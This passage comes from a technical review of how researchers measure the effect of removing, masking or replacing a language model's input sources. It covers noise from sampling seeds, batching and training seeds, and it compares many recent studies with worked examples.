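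The results for gpt-oss were much weaker. It had only 3.6 more helpful wrong messages than expected by chance (interval −8.7 to 18.8). To avoid selection bias, Yang and colleagues also selected messages using the first two blocks and measured their effects in the other three. Gemma's helpful wrong messages still added 37.4 points, but those of gpt-oss added nothing. The new test couldn't be assessed for gpt-oss under the original scoring. Under a revised scoring, 3 of 23 messages passed, against a bound of 2.89. Two of the three passed mainly because the listener ran out of space before finishing its answer when the message was removed.

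For gpt-oss, the method did find about 20 more harmful wrong messages than expected and about 39 more helpful correct ones. The second figure fell to about 13 when the experimenters excluded unfinished answers. So gpt-oss did respond to its messages, but this study gives little reason to think wrong ones reliably helped it. The study also tested only one listener from each family, so it can't show whether Gemma or gpt-oss is more typical.

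### Was it the content or the space it took up?

Removing a message also shortens the input and moves the later messages up. To check whether this explained the benefit, Yang and colleagues replaced messages with neutral text of the same number of words in the same position. As with Cheng and colleagues' mismatched caches, the effect of removal then splits into the value of the content and the value of having some text of that length there:

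full pool − message removed = (full pool − neutral text) + (neutral text − message removed)

For 165 of Gemma's wrong messages that had looked helpful in the first replay, the listener did 25.5 points better with the message than without it, and 20.0 points better than with neutral text (interval 7.6 to 32.2). The message's content therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the benefit, though the interval for that share is wide (40% to 112%). Each condition had only one new run per message, so the result applies only to the messages as a group.

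The result was less clear for harmful messages. The listener did 12.3 points worse with the message than without it, but only 8.3 points worse than with neutral text, and the interval for the 8.3-point difference just includes zero.

A message can also influence the listener without helping it. When a wrong message was in the pool, distinctive numbers from its working appeared more often in the listener's working. The increase was 12.4 points for helpful messages and 12.5 for harmful ones, so the amount of reuse didn't predict whether a message helped.

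More runs make each of these comparisons more precise, but they don't change what is being compared. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, proved that deleting an agent's message measures the value of having that agent present, which can differ from the value of that message compared with others the agent might have written. They instead replace the message with alternatives from the same agent and let the rest of the team finish the task several times with each.

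Getting a reliable ranking takes many runs. A ranking based on four runs per alternative had a correlation of 0.69 with a separate ranking based on 16 runs. Two rankings based on 16 runs each agreed only slightly better, at 0.73.

### Messages that change one another's value

In the rolling problem, A was needed while B was present, but nobody ran the listener without both. Perhaps A's formula mattered only because it countered B's 39.67, or perhaps the listener could never have solved the problem without it. The *interaction* between two messages distinguishes these cases. For messages i and j, it is

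interaction = v(all) − v(all except i) − v(all except j) + v(all except both)

where v is the listener's chance of being right. If the effects of two messages simply add up, the interaction is zero. If either message is enough, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and if both are needed, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. With A and B, the first three terms come to 0.325 − 0 − 0.95, or −0.625. If the listener were always right without both messages, the interaction would be +0.375, and if it were always wrong, −0.625.

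Yang and colleagues estimated interactions in pools of three and four messages. They averaged the squared interactions, so that positive and negative ones wouldn't cancel, and subtracted the part due to noise. The result for Gemma was 0.022, which corresponds to a typical interaction of about 15 points, so the value of a message to Gemma depended on which others were in the pool. Because squaring removes the sign, the result doesn't show whether Gemma's messages more often replaced one another or depended on one another. For gpt-oss the result was 0.005, and the interval included zero.

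When the pool stays the same, the measured values help predict new runs. Yang and colleagues used four of the five blocks to decide whether to keep all five messages or remove one, then scored the choice on the fifth block. For Gemma, this was 2.6 points more accurate than always keeping all five messages, and 1.6 points more accurate than the best rule based only on which proposed answers were correct. Most of the 1.6-point gain came from pools where all five answers were wrong, so correctness could not help in choosing between them.

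This isn't yet practical for filtering messages. Deciding what to remove took 56 calls per problem, half of them to grade the listener's answers against the known solution, and someone who has the solution doesn't need the listener. Yang and colleagues also tried methods that take less compute and don't need the solution. Across both model families, removing the message that a language model judged least useful was only 0.04 points better than removing one at random, while choosing by replay was 2.56 points better.

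## The same test under a fixed seed and under new seeds

Fixing the sampling seed so that the listener makes the same random choices with and without a source doesn't fully remove the need for repeated runs. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) repeated its evaluations five times with the same sampling seed. Most queries gave identical results, but about 5% varied between complete failure and complete success. Large effects were still clear despite this variation. On one dataset, giving the model some context raised its score by about 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

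The most detailed studies of seeds replace single tokens in a model's own answer, remove components of the model, or leave out training examples, rather than remove sources. Only some of their lessons apply to removing sources.

### Why identical requests can get different answers

A sampling seed fixes the random numbers, but the token each number selects also depends on the model's probabilities. Suppose the random number is 0.69999, and the program writes "Thursday" if the number is below that word's probability and "Friday" otherwise. The answer is "Thursday" if the probability is 0.70000, but "Friday" if it is 0.69998. At temperature 0, a tiny difference in probability can likewise change which of two almost equally probable tokens is selected. The model then continues from a different text, so the rest of the answer may change too.

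The probabilities vary because computers round after each addition, which makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 three times gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time. Adding the three 4s first gives 12, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,012, which rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the changes in the order of additions to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and its *kernels*, the small programs that run on the graphics chip, divide up the additions differently depending on how many requests there are. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit. But multiplying one row alone gave a different result from multiplying it with 2,047 others. Users can't control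 who else is using the server, so the results look random to them even though the server's calculation is deterministic.

*Batch-invariant kernels* solve this by adding the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch, but they have been slow. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case where one request that needed deterministic output cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the deterministic modes of two widely used engines took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard settings, while their method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. With standard settings, changing only the load on the server changed a model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

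### Replaying the same token

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how much this matters when researchers look for the decisive token in a model's working. They cut off a written solution just before one token, then have the model finish it several times from the original token and several times from the runner-up. The token's credit is

credit = share of right answers after the original token − share of right answers after the alternative

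This resembles a leave-one-out effect, except that the experimenter replaces the token instead of deleting it. If three of four continuations are correct with the original token and two of four are correct with the alternative, the credit is 0.25.

The models solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Matteson tested only close choices, where the model's top token was less than 2.7 times as probable as the next, and estimated the credit for each three times with the same sampling seeds. The *resume* continued from the intermediate results stored while the model wrote the solution. The *repeat* submitted the same batch of requests again. The *re-feed* cleared the stored results and gave the model the text so far as a new prompt, as published methods do. The text is the same in all three, but a model processes a prompt in large chunks and its own output token by token, so re-feeding groups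 the additions differently.

The table shows how often the credit changed between positive, zero and negative, compared with the resume.

| Model | Continuations per token | Changed in the repeat | Changed in the re-feed | Changed from positive to negative, or the reverse, in the re-feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 15.1% | 33.8% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 10.4% | 35.7% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 23.0% | 36.8% | 5.9% |
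| Qwen2.5-7B, always choosing the most probable token | 1 | 13.8% | 40.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning | 4 | 9.1% | 35.4% | 3.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 | 20.8% | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with batch-invariant kernels | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The repeat gives a noise floor of 9% to 23%, and re-feeding adds 14 to 28 percentage points. Random sampling can't explain the changes, because they were just as common when the model always chose its most probable continuation. With batch-invariant kernels, each of the 395 tokens had the same credit in all three versions. This is strong evidence that rounding caused the differences, although Matteson ran that check on only one model and ten problems.

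The percentages overstate the noise for a typical token. They exclude tokens whose credit was zero in every version, which left only 106 of the 395 tokens in the batch-invariant run. They also include tokens whose credit was nonzero only in the re-feed, each of which automatically counts as a change. If we count only tokens with nonzero credit in the resume, re-feeding adds 7 to 21 points.

Most of the changes were also small. With four continuations, the credit moves in steps of 0.25, so a single different ending can turn zero into a positive or negative value. Full reversals were rare, at 0.5% to 6.2% in the re-feed. The errors nearly cancelled out. In the main setting, re-feeding shifted the average credit by −0.011 (interval −0.029 to 0.006), so conclusions based on averages over many tokens are fairly safe.

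Choosing individual tokens is less safe. Some training methods keep only tokens with large effects, and Matteson imitated them by selecting tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction. The overlap between two selections is the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either. In the main setting, the selection from the resume had an overlap of 0.84 with the one from the repeat and 0.68 with the one from the re-feed. If each selection had 100 tokens, the resume would share 91 with the repeat and 81 with the re-feed. For Phi-4-mini, it would share only 77 and 51.

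With 16 continuations, the two figures would be 98 and 95, so more continuations made the selection much more stable. The share of credits that changed sign stayed high because finer steps allow many tiny nonzero values, which easily become zero.

### What this means for a listener's sources

A removal test is most like the re-feed, because each run gives the listener a new prompt. Matteson never compared two re-feeds with each other, so the study gives no noise floor for this case. Matteson also chose tokens where small differences were likely to matter. For whole messages, the two identical calls in the previous section disagreed less often. Experimenters should therefore measure the noise floor on their own questions and server.

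Re-feeding matters more directly when the listener is an agent whose sources include its own earlier notes. Rebuilding an episode from a text log restores the words but not the exact numerical state the agent was in when it continued from them.

With access to token probabilities, an experimenter can avoid most of this noise by scoring a fixed answer. Matteson also compared the log-probability of the first token after each replay point. In 90% of cases it differed by no more than 0.0037 in the repeat and 0.048 in the re-feed. In the delivery example, the log-probability of "Thursday" fell by 1.1, more than 20 times the larger of these differences. Small differences can add up over a long answer, but they are unlikely to hide an effect of that size.

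Batch-invariant kernels make a result repeatable, but not necessarily typical. With a fixed seed and these kernels, the listener that wavers between "Thursday" and "Friday" gives the same answer on every run. Removing an irrelevant message may still shift the probabilities slightly and change the answer when the choice is close. The experimenter will then see the same change on every rerun, with a noise floor of exactly zero, and may wrongly conclude that the message supplied the day. Only new sampling seeds would show that the listener often gives each answer, whether or not the message is present.

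In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) generated new answers in a setting much closer to a listener's sources. They saved the transcripts of a GPT-5.4 search agent and rewrote one retrieved page either as continuous prose or with headings and lists. The model then wrote its final answer again, with the rest of the transcript unchanged. On average, it cited the page 0.50 more times when the page had headings and lists.

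To measure the noise, Selvam and Ghosh generated a new set of answers for 30 groups of questions. The average effect was 0.54 citations the first time and 0.55 the second, but 15% of the decisions about whether to cite the page at all changed. They estimated that randomness in generation accounts for 45% of the variance in the effects measured from single answers. Averaging two answers per condition would reduce that share to about 29%. Selvam and Ghosh rewrote sources instead of removing them, but as with Matteson's tokens, the average was much more stable than the individual results.

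### Ten models from ten training seeds

New sampling seeds show how one model's answers vary. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, changed the training seed instead. Ye trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to sort or reverse lists of numbers. Each had 16 attention heads and four other blocks, one per layer. Ye replaced the output of each of these 20 components in turn with its average value and measured how much accuracy fell on lists longer than those used in training. Unlike source removal, this test shows which parts of the model matter, not which parts of the input.

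The main result is a correlation between two rankings of the same 20 components within one model. One ranking uses the damage from removing each component, and the other uses the size of its gradient, which measures how strongly the model's error responds to small changes in the component's weights. Gradients take much less computation than removals, so a high correlation would make them a useful substitute. The correlation doesn't show whether removal gives the same ranking in models trained from different seeds, though readers could easily mistake it for agreement between seeds.

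For reversing lists, the correlation was between 0.59 and 0.82 in nine models. For sorting, it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 in ten models, with an average of 0.27. In the sorting models, Ye also removed components that rank much higher by gradient than by removal, both one at a time and together. The table shows six of the ten seeds.

| Training seed | Correlation between gradient and removal damage | Average fall in accuracy, one component removed | Fall in accuracy, components removed together |
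|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.55 | 9.0 points | 14.0 points |
| 123 | 0.64 | 4.0 points | 52.0 points |
| 456 | 0.00 | 9.5 points | 41.0 points |
| 2020 | −0.18 | 3.6 points | 53.0 points |
| 3030 | 0.41 | −1.3 points | 10.0 points |
| 4040 | 0.15 | −0.5 points | 73.0 points |

A researcher who had trained only with seed 123 might recommend gradients as a rough guide to the effect of removal, while one who had trained only with seed 2020 might conclude that they are slightly worse than having no guide. The redundancy results differ as much between seeds. With seed 42, removing the components together did little more damage than removing one. With seed 4040, removing them one at a time slightly improved accuracy on average, but removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero.

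Ten seeds are enough to show that the average correlation is probably positive, but the standard 95% interval is wide, from about 0.09 to 0.45. The differences between seeds may partly reflect the small number of components. If we drew 20 random pairs from a population with a true correlation of 0.27, the measured correlation would vary with a standard deviation of a little over 0.2, and the standard deviation across Ye's seeds was 0.24. The wide range across seeds shows that a single model gives a poor estimate of the relation between gradients and removal, but it doesn't prove that this relation differs much from one training run to another.

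Across all ten seeds, removing one component lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing the components together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint effect as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this compares several components with one. If their effects added up, removing two would lower accuracy by about 6 points, and removing 3.5, the average number of such heads in a model, would lower it by about 11. The joint loss is still four to seven times these amounts, so the components clearly compensated for one another, as overlapping messages do.

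The pattern across layers was more consistent. Of the 31 attention heads that mattered much more than expected from their gradients, 17 were in the last of the four layers. One head in that layer was among them in seven of the ten models, which Ye takes as evidence that it has a real function. But heads in the same layer are interchangeable before training, so their numbering has no meaning across seeds. If the 17 cases had been spread at random among the layer's four heads, one head would have reached seven about a quarter of the time.

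Studies of model components rarely include this kind of comparison. *Position* (2026) observes that most analyses of circuits in language models use a single model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's effect also varies widely between inputs, even when they calculate it exactly.

Ye's results are a reason to test groups of a listener's sources as well as single ones, and to expect different models to depend on the same group differently. They don't show how large those differences will be. Ye's models were tiny, and their components learned to work together during training, whereas a listener's sources are separate texts that the listener may never have seen before.

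### What it costs to average over training seeds

Removing a part from a finished model also differs from training a model without it, because a model can learn during training to do without the part. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) compared the two for a network that labels genetic sequences. Removing some blocks after training lowered accuracy by 0.29, but leaving them out from the start lowered it by only 0.02. The results of removal also varied 6.7 times as much between seeds as those of retraining, though this ratio is rough because there were only three seeds.

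To find the true effect of a training example, researchers have to retrain the model without it, so every measurement depends on a training seed. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) did this in *LoRIF* to check a method that predicts the effects from gradients. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 1,024 passages from Wikipedia, then retrained it 50 times, each time leaving out a different randomly chosen passage. They did this for each of 50 seeds, which took 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs.

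Li and colleagues paired the runs to reduce the noise. With a given seed, every model started from the same weights and saw the passages in the same order. Removing a passage only reduced its batch from eight passages to seven. If the results of two paired runs each have variance σ² across seeds and correlate at ρ, the variance of their average difference over S seeds is

2σ²(1 − ρ) / S

A correlation of 0.9 therefore reduces the noise as much as using ten times as many unpaired seeds. Using the same sampling seeds with and without a message can reduce the noise in a listener test in the same way, but the benefit shrinks once the two answers diverge.

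LoRIF's predictions had an average correlation of 0.397 with the measured effects, compared with 0.365 for an earlier method, LoGRA. The 95% intervals, 0.385 to 0.408 and 0.353 to 0.377, don't overlap. However, they come from resampling the 487 test passages, so they don't include the uncertainty from choosing these 50 seeds or 50 training passages. Even after 2,550 runs, it is unclear how well the methods would do on another model or training set.

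Noise in the measured effects also makes a good prediction method look worse. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, use the formula

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

where R is the number of training seeds per dataset and λ is the variance caused by training randomness divided by the variance caused by changing the data. They estimated λ by training three models on many random halves of their datasets. From their estimates, we can calculate the correlation that a perfect method would appear to have.

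| Model and task | λ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, classifying images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT, matching questions to answers | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 small, predicting text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The seed may have mattered less for the two language models because they started from pretrained weights, while the image model started from random ones. These figures are for removing half of the data. Removing one passage has a much smaller effect, but the training noise stays about the same, so λ should be much higher. This helps justify the 50 seeds in the LoRIF test.

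An alternative to averaging is to train twice on each subset, which is enough to estimate the noise and correct the correlation for it. Vary and colleagues used this correction to reproduce the standard five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs. A researcher who compares attribution scores with a listener's fresh answers can make a similar correction by running each condition at least twice. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), which studies models that analyze heart scans, also uses independent repeats to estimate how reliable its removals are.

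New training seeds matter for a listener's sources when a researcher claims that a removal test works for a whole type of listener. Training a large language model 50 times would be far too expensive, so in practice the comparison has to use existing models, which also differ in data and design. Fine-tuning one model with several seeds costs less, but the copies share most of their training. Zhou and colleagues, who did this, caution that five seeds and a single model may be too few for broader conclusions.

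## Deleting, masking or replacing the source

An experimenter can remove a source by deleting its text from the input, leaving the text in place but masking it from the model, or replacing it with other content. All three methods remove the same information, but each also changes something else about the input, and the measured effect includes that change.

Deleting Agent A's message about the delivery shortens the input and moves B's and C's messages to earlier positions. *Masking* keeps every word where it is but blocks attention to A's message, so later tokens can't draw on it directly. Replacing the message puts other text in its place, such as the neutral text of equal length that Yang and colleagues used.

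| Method | Length and positions | What later text keeps from the source | What stands in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, then reread the rest | Shorter, and later text moves up | Only what its words repeat | Nothing |
| Mask for the answer only | Unchanged | What its words repeat, and what its internal states absorbed | Text that the answer can't read |
| Mask for all later text | Unchanged | Only what its words repeat | Text that nothing later can read |
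| Replace, then reread the rest | Unchanged if the lengths match | Only what its words repeat | Other content, which the listener reads |

A token's internal states (the intermediate results in the key-value cache) depend on earlier text, so the states for B's message can carry information from A's message that isn't in B's words. None of the four methods changes those words. If B wrote "Thursday" only because A had, "Thursday" will still be in B's message when A's is gone, and the experimenter would have to run B again to learn what it would have written without A's message.

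### What later text keeps

In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, separated the effect of moving later text from the effect of recomputing its states. They gave three models histories in which an update replaces an earlier fact. In one example, Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, is the creator of the character Abe Sapien until an update names Andrew Stanton of Pixar instead. Zhou and colleagues hid the outdated record about the creator and asked who employed the creator according to the earlier records.

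With the record masked and the later states kept, the models still answered 74% to 82% of 600 such questions correctly. Closing the gap, so that later text moved up but kept its states, changed these scores by at most 1.2 points. Recomputing the later states without the record, at their original positions, lowered the scores by 20 to 41 points. In this test, the later states had kept much of the masked information. Keeping them could also lead to wrong answers, since recomputing them raised the scores of the two Qwen models by 7.3 and 11.5 points on questions about the updated facts.

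Two other papers found similar traces. In *MEMENTO* (2026), a small classifier recovered the digits of a passcode with 60% to 70% accuracy from the states of later text whose words were unrelated to the passcode. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) reports that a family name mentioned only before a stored passage could occasionally resurface when a model reused the passage's states without the name. An experimenter who masks a source only for the answer may therefore underestimate its effect. AttriBoT avoids this problem because it reuses only the states of text before the removed source.

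### Inputs unlike any the model has seen

A placeholder can make an input so unusual that the model's predictions shift in a systematic direction, which researchers call *missingness bias*. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a model that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. A removal test would wrongly attribute the diagnosis to those parts.

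Their remedy is a linear adjustment of the model's output scores, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on complete ones. This takes little computation, but it may also remove some of the change caused by a real loss of information. It also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it suits diagnoses better than free text.

The choice of placeholder can matter more than the choice of source. Yan and colleagues hid random text passages by replacing every token with the same average embedding (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model). Whichever passage they hid, this lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.70 per token, making each answer token about 5.5 times less probable. Blank tokens lowered it by only 0.03 per token, or about 3% in probability. On video and audio, the same two kinds of placeholder gave similar results.

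*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) compares six ways of hiding parts of an image or a question and argues for attention masking, because black pixels still carry information. But masking can also put a model in an unfamiliar situation, and in one study it reversed the main result.

### Synergy with deletion, none with masking

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, analysed 325 claims from student essays, each supported by exactly two premises. The premises are the sources, and the claim is the fixed answer that Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model, scores. The information that a premise provides is

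I(premise) = log₂ p(claim | premise) − log₂ p(claim | no premise)

divided by the number of tokens in the claim. One bit per token means that the premise doubles the probability of a typical token.

Goodall and colleagues divide the information that the two premises provide together into three kinds. *Redundancy* is what either premise provides alone, *unique information* is what only one of them provides, and *synergy* is what becomes available only when the two are combined. In their example, two witnesses to a theft both say the thief is a man, so that information is redundant. One adds that he wore glasses and the other that he wore a striped shirt, so each provides unique information. The synergy is that the two statements single out one suspect only when combined.

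To put numbers on these parts, one has to choose a measure of redundancy. Goodall and colleagues use the smaller of the two individual terms, and synergy then follows by subtraction:

synergy = I(both) − I(premise 1) − I(premise 2) + redundancy

They calculated everything twice, once deleting the excluded premises and once masking them.

| Average, in bits per token | Deletion | Masking | Difference |
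|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 alone | 0.836 | 6.680 | +5.844 |
| Premise 2 alone | 0.819 | 6.506 | +5.687 |
| Both premises | 1.343 | 6.741 | +5.398 |
| Redundancy | 0.633 | 6.357 | +5.724 |
| Synergy | +0.321 | −0.088 | −0.409 |

With deletion, synergy is 1.343 − 0.836 − 0.819 + 0.633 = 0.321, so the premises together provide more information about the claim than the sum of their separate contributions. With masking, it is 6.741 − 6.680 − 6.506 + 6.357 = −0.088, and the finding disappears. The sign of the synergy changed for 59% of the claims.

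Goodall and colleagues report that masking inflated the information terms by 5.5 to 5.9 bits, although the differences in their table range from 5.4 to 5.8. An equal increase in every term would have cancelled out, because the formula adds two terms and subtracts two. But the term for both premises together rose by 0.29 to 0.45 bits less than the terms for single premises did, and the synergy was only 0.32 bits to begin with.

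They attribute the inflation to the masked words, which still take up space and push the claim to a later position. This can't be the whole explanation, because every term is a difference from a baseline run in which both premises are masked. That run is as long as the others, so a shift common to all the masked runs would cancel. More likely, masking both premises made the claim much harder to predict than leaving them out did, which would raise all three information terms.

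The two methods also differ when both premises are present. With deletion, the model can attend to the first premise when it reads the second. The masking method, as Goodall and colleagues define it, also blocks attention between the premises so that their order doesn't matter. This may have lowered the term for both premises, and therefore the synergy.

The positive result was fragile in other ways too. Pairs of premises from unrelated essays had more synergy than the real pairs, at 0.51 bits, and a different measure of redundancy halved the real pairs' synergy to 0.15 bits. Using the smaller term as redundancy can also show overlap where there is none. The two messages that give the day and the time of a delivery carry one bit each, and the formula gives them one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, although neither repeats the other and each is useful alone.

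The reversal may also be specific to one model. With deletion, synergy was 0.81 bits in Mistral-7B and 1.21 bits in Phi-3-mini. A drop of 0.41 bits would have left both positive, though bits aren't strictly comparable between models.

Goodall and colleagues recommend deletion when the sources are independent texts, such as premises, and masking when they are turns in a conversation. Deleting one speaker's turns changes the positions and internal states of every later message. Masking cuts only the direct link from those turns to the message under study and keeps the conversation the same length. This rule is sensible for measuring direct influence, but masking that one link leaves out whatever reached the listener through other messages, which Zhou and colleagues' results suggest can be a lot. To measure the total effect, an experimenter should delete the source or mask it for all later text,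 and rerun the other speakers if their replies depended on it.

### Blocking more than the whole effect

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, used masking to find out how one agent's message influences another. Three copies of a model answer a question separately, then read one another's responses. Batra and colleagues took cases where the listener had answered X and every peer that disagreed with it had answered Y. They measured how far the listener leaned towards the peers:

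margin = log p(Y) − log p(X)

Then they masked the disagreeing messages for all later text, in every layer that allows it, and calculated

share removed = (margin with messages − margin with mask) / (margin with messages − margin with filler)

The paper describes a share of 100% as removing as much influence as deleting the message. But the comparison run replaces each message with filler of the same length, made by repeating a neutral sentence about working carefully.

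The share was 132% for Llama-3.1-8B (interval 122% to 144%), 117% for Gemma-4-E4B (111% to 123%) and 80% for Qwen3.5-9B (75% to 84%). A share above 100% means that the mask moves the listener further from the peers' answer than filler does. For example, if the margin is 2.0 with the messages and 0 with filler, a share of 132% puts the margin with the mask at −0.64.

Batra and colleagues interpret shares above 100% as "all of the effect", which is reasonable if the question is whether the influence depends on attention. But both intervals lie well above 100%, so masking a message and replacing it with filler can't be equivalent ways of removing it. Perhaps the listener still treats the filler as a response from a peer. Masking an equally long part of the listener's own earlier response increased the peers' influence by 14% on Qwen and 20% on Gemma, so masking does not in itself push answers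 away from the peers.

Qwen differs because only 8 of its 32 layers use ordinary attention. The other 24 carry earlier text forward in a running summary, which a mask can't act on, so the messages could still reach the answer through those layers. Batra and colleagues conclude that about a fifth of the influence survived. The true figure may be higher, because 80% leaves more than a fifth if a complete block on Qwen would also have exceeded 100%. Qwen was the only model of this mixed type in the study. However, a second test that didn't use masks also found that information about a message's source stayed at its original position through more of Qwen's layers.

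The effect of masking also depends on which text the mask applies to. Masking the messages only for the token where the listener gives its answer removed 20% to 30% of their influence, even when the mask was applied at all available layers. Most of the influence had therefore passed through the text between the messages and the answer.

### Deleted or "Not Recorded"

Deletion and replacement can also give nearly the same result. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer survey questions as if it were a particular participant in the European Social Survey, described by 31 of that person's real attributes, such as country, health and personal values. For each of 15 questions, they withheld the three attributes that best predicted the model's answers, either by deleting those lines or by replacing the values with "Not Recorded". Each version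 produced 15,000 answers.

| Compared with the complete description | Lines deleted | "Not Recorded" |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in answers still predictable from the attributes | 53.7% | 51.1% |
| Answers changed | 52.9% | 54.3% |
| Average change, in standard deviations of human answers | 0.523 | 0.538 |

The noise floor for changed answers was 29.5%, so both methods changed about 23 to 25 percentage points more answers than chance would. The 2.6-point difference in predictable variation is probably real (interval 0.5 to 4.6), but it is small compared with the loss of nearly half that both methods caused. Shortening the prompt can't explain that loss, because it was just as large when the lines stayed.

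This study had few of the conditions that caused trouble in the others. Each line states a separate fact, nobody wrote one line in response to another, and the model read the whole prompt from the start each time. "Not Recorded" is also an ordinary entry in a form, unlike a passage of identical embeddings. However, the two methods were shown to agree on only one model. The agreement is also between averages, so the methods could have changed different answers and still produced these percentages.

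### Two frames or all of them

A study of heart scans shows that how much of a source experimenters remove can matter as much as how they remove it. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim tested models that watch a 32-frame ultrasound clip and estimate how much of its blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. They replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan, because a black patch would itself be a signal. As a control, they did the same to an equal area outside the ventricle.

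When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in all 32 frames of each clip, the estimate of one model, VideoMAE, moved twice as much as when they replaced the control area. Experts had traced the ventricle in only two frames, so these were the natural ones to alter, but replacing it only there moved the estimate by 0.0173, compared with 0.0182 for the control area, a ratio of 0.95. The model seems to ignore the ventricle in the two-frame test because the other 30 frames still show it, much as B's message still contains "Thursday" when A's is gone.

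The second result holds on average but not for every scan. Even when Han and Kim altered all frames, 62% of scans showed no clear change, whether they replaced the ventricle or the area highlighted by an attribution map. When they altered two frames, 95% showed no clear change. A second model, R(2+1)D, depended more on the ventricle, with a ratio of 6.0.

Han and Kim also trained VideoMAE with three seeds and compared two scores. *Overlap* is the share of the map's highlighted area that lies inside the ventricle. The *AUC* is the chance that a scan where the model depends strongly on the ventricle has higher overlap than one where it doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

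| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.465 | 0.520 | 0.505 |
| AUC | 0.515 | 0.508 | 0.513 |

They recommend reporting the AUC, partly because it varied eight times less between seeds than overlap did, relative to its size. But the AUC was stable because it was close to 0.5 every time, which means that overlap barely predicted which scans the model needed the ventricle for. Measured from chance level instead of zero, the AUC varied by about 30% and overlap by about 8%.

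The measured effects of removal were highly reliable, scoring 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 means no noise. These scores come from repeating the random replacements on the same trained models, so they don't cover differences between training runs. Han and Kim didn't compare the ratio of 2.0 across the three seeds, and they trained R(2+1)D only once, so the gap between 2.0 and 6.0 could reflect the particular training runs as well as the two designs.

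## Speakers who describe a scene to a listener that sees no image

Developers also use removal effects to train teams of agents, by rewarding the speakers whose messages helped. If the team improves, that doesn't prove the effects correctly identified who helped. To measure a message's effect, developers must choose between deleting it and replacing it. Chaudhuri and Ghosh (2026), in *Bridging Blind Spots With Words*, tried rewards based on each method and got very different results.

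In the task, two to six speakers each see one view of the same scene, such as a city block from different angles. Each speaker reads a question about the scene, but not the possible answers, and writes one message of about 60 words. The listener reads the question, the possible answers and the messages, but sees no image. The speakers and the listener run on the same model. For comparison, a *centralised* version of that model sees every view and answers alone.

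The 10,007 questions come from six existing benchmarks. A larger model *certifies* them by trying to answer each one with no image and then with each view alone. The main results leave out questions that model could answer with no image.

Training changes only the speakers. They write four sets of messages for each question, and the reward R for a set is the probability the listener assigns to the correct option.

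### Silence or another message

*Joint credit* gives every speaker in a set the same score, which is the set's reward minus the average of the four, divided by their standard deviation. A speaker who contributed nothing therefore gets as much credit as one who supplied the answer. *Removal credit* adds each speaker's leave-one-out effect:

removal credit of speaker i = joint credit + λ × (R − R without speaker i's message) / s

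Here λ sets the weight of the effect, and s is the standard deviation of these effects within the group. *Substitution credit* drops the joint term and compares the message with others by the same speaker:

substitution credit of speaker i = R − average R with speaker i's message replaced by its messages from the other sets

Chaudhuri and Ghosh point out that silencing a speaker also changes how many observers there seem to be. The listener's prompt begins with that number, and a listener may combine four reports differently from five. Substitution keeps the number fixed. As in the earlier comparisons with neutral text, the leave-one-out effect also includes the value of having some message rather than none from that speaker, which substitution credit leaves out.

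Suppose a speaker is equally likely to write message X or message Y. The listener gives the correct option a probability of 0.8 with X, 0.6 with Y and 0.3 with neither.

| Message | Leave-one-out effect | Compared with the speaker's average message |
|---|---|---|
| X | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Y | +0.3 | −0.1 |

The two columns disagree as explanations of Y, which helped the listener but was worse than this speaker's average message. They are equivalent on average for training, because X's credit is 0.2 higher than Y's in both. The probabilities of a speaker's possible messages must add up to 1, so raising every message's credit by the same amount doesn't favour any of them.

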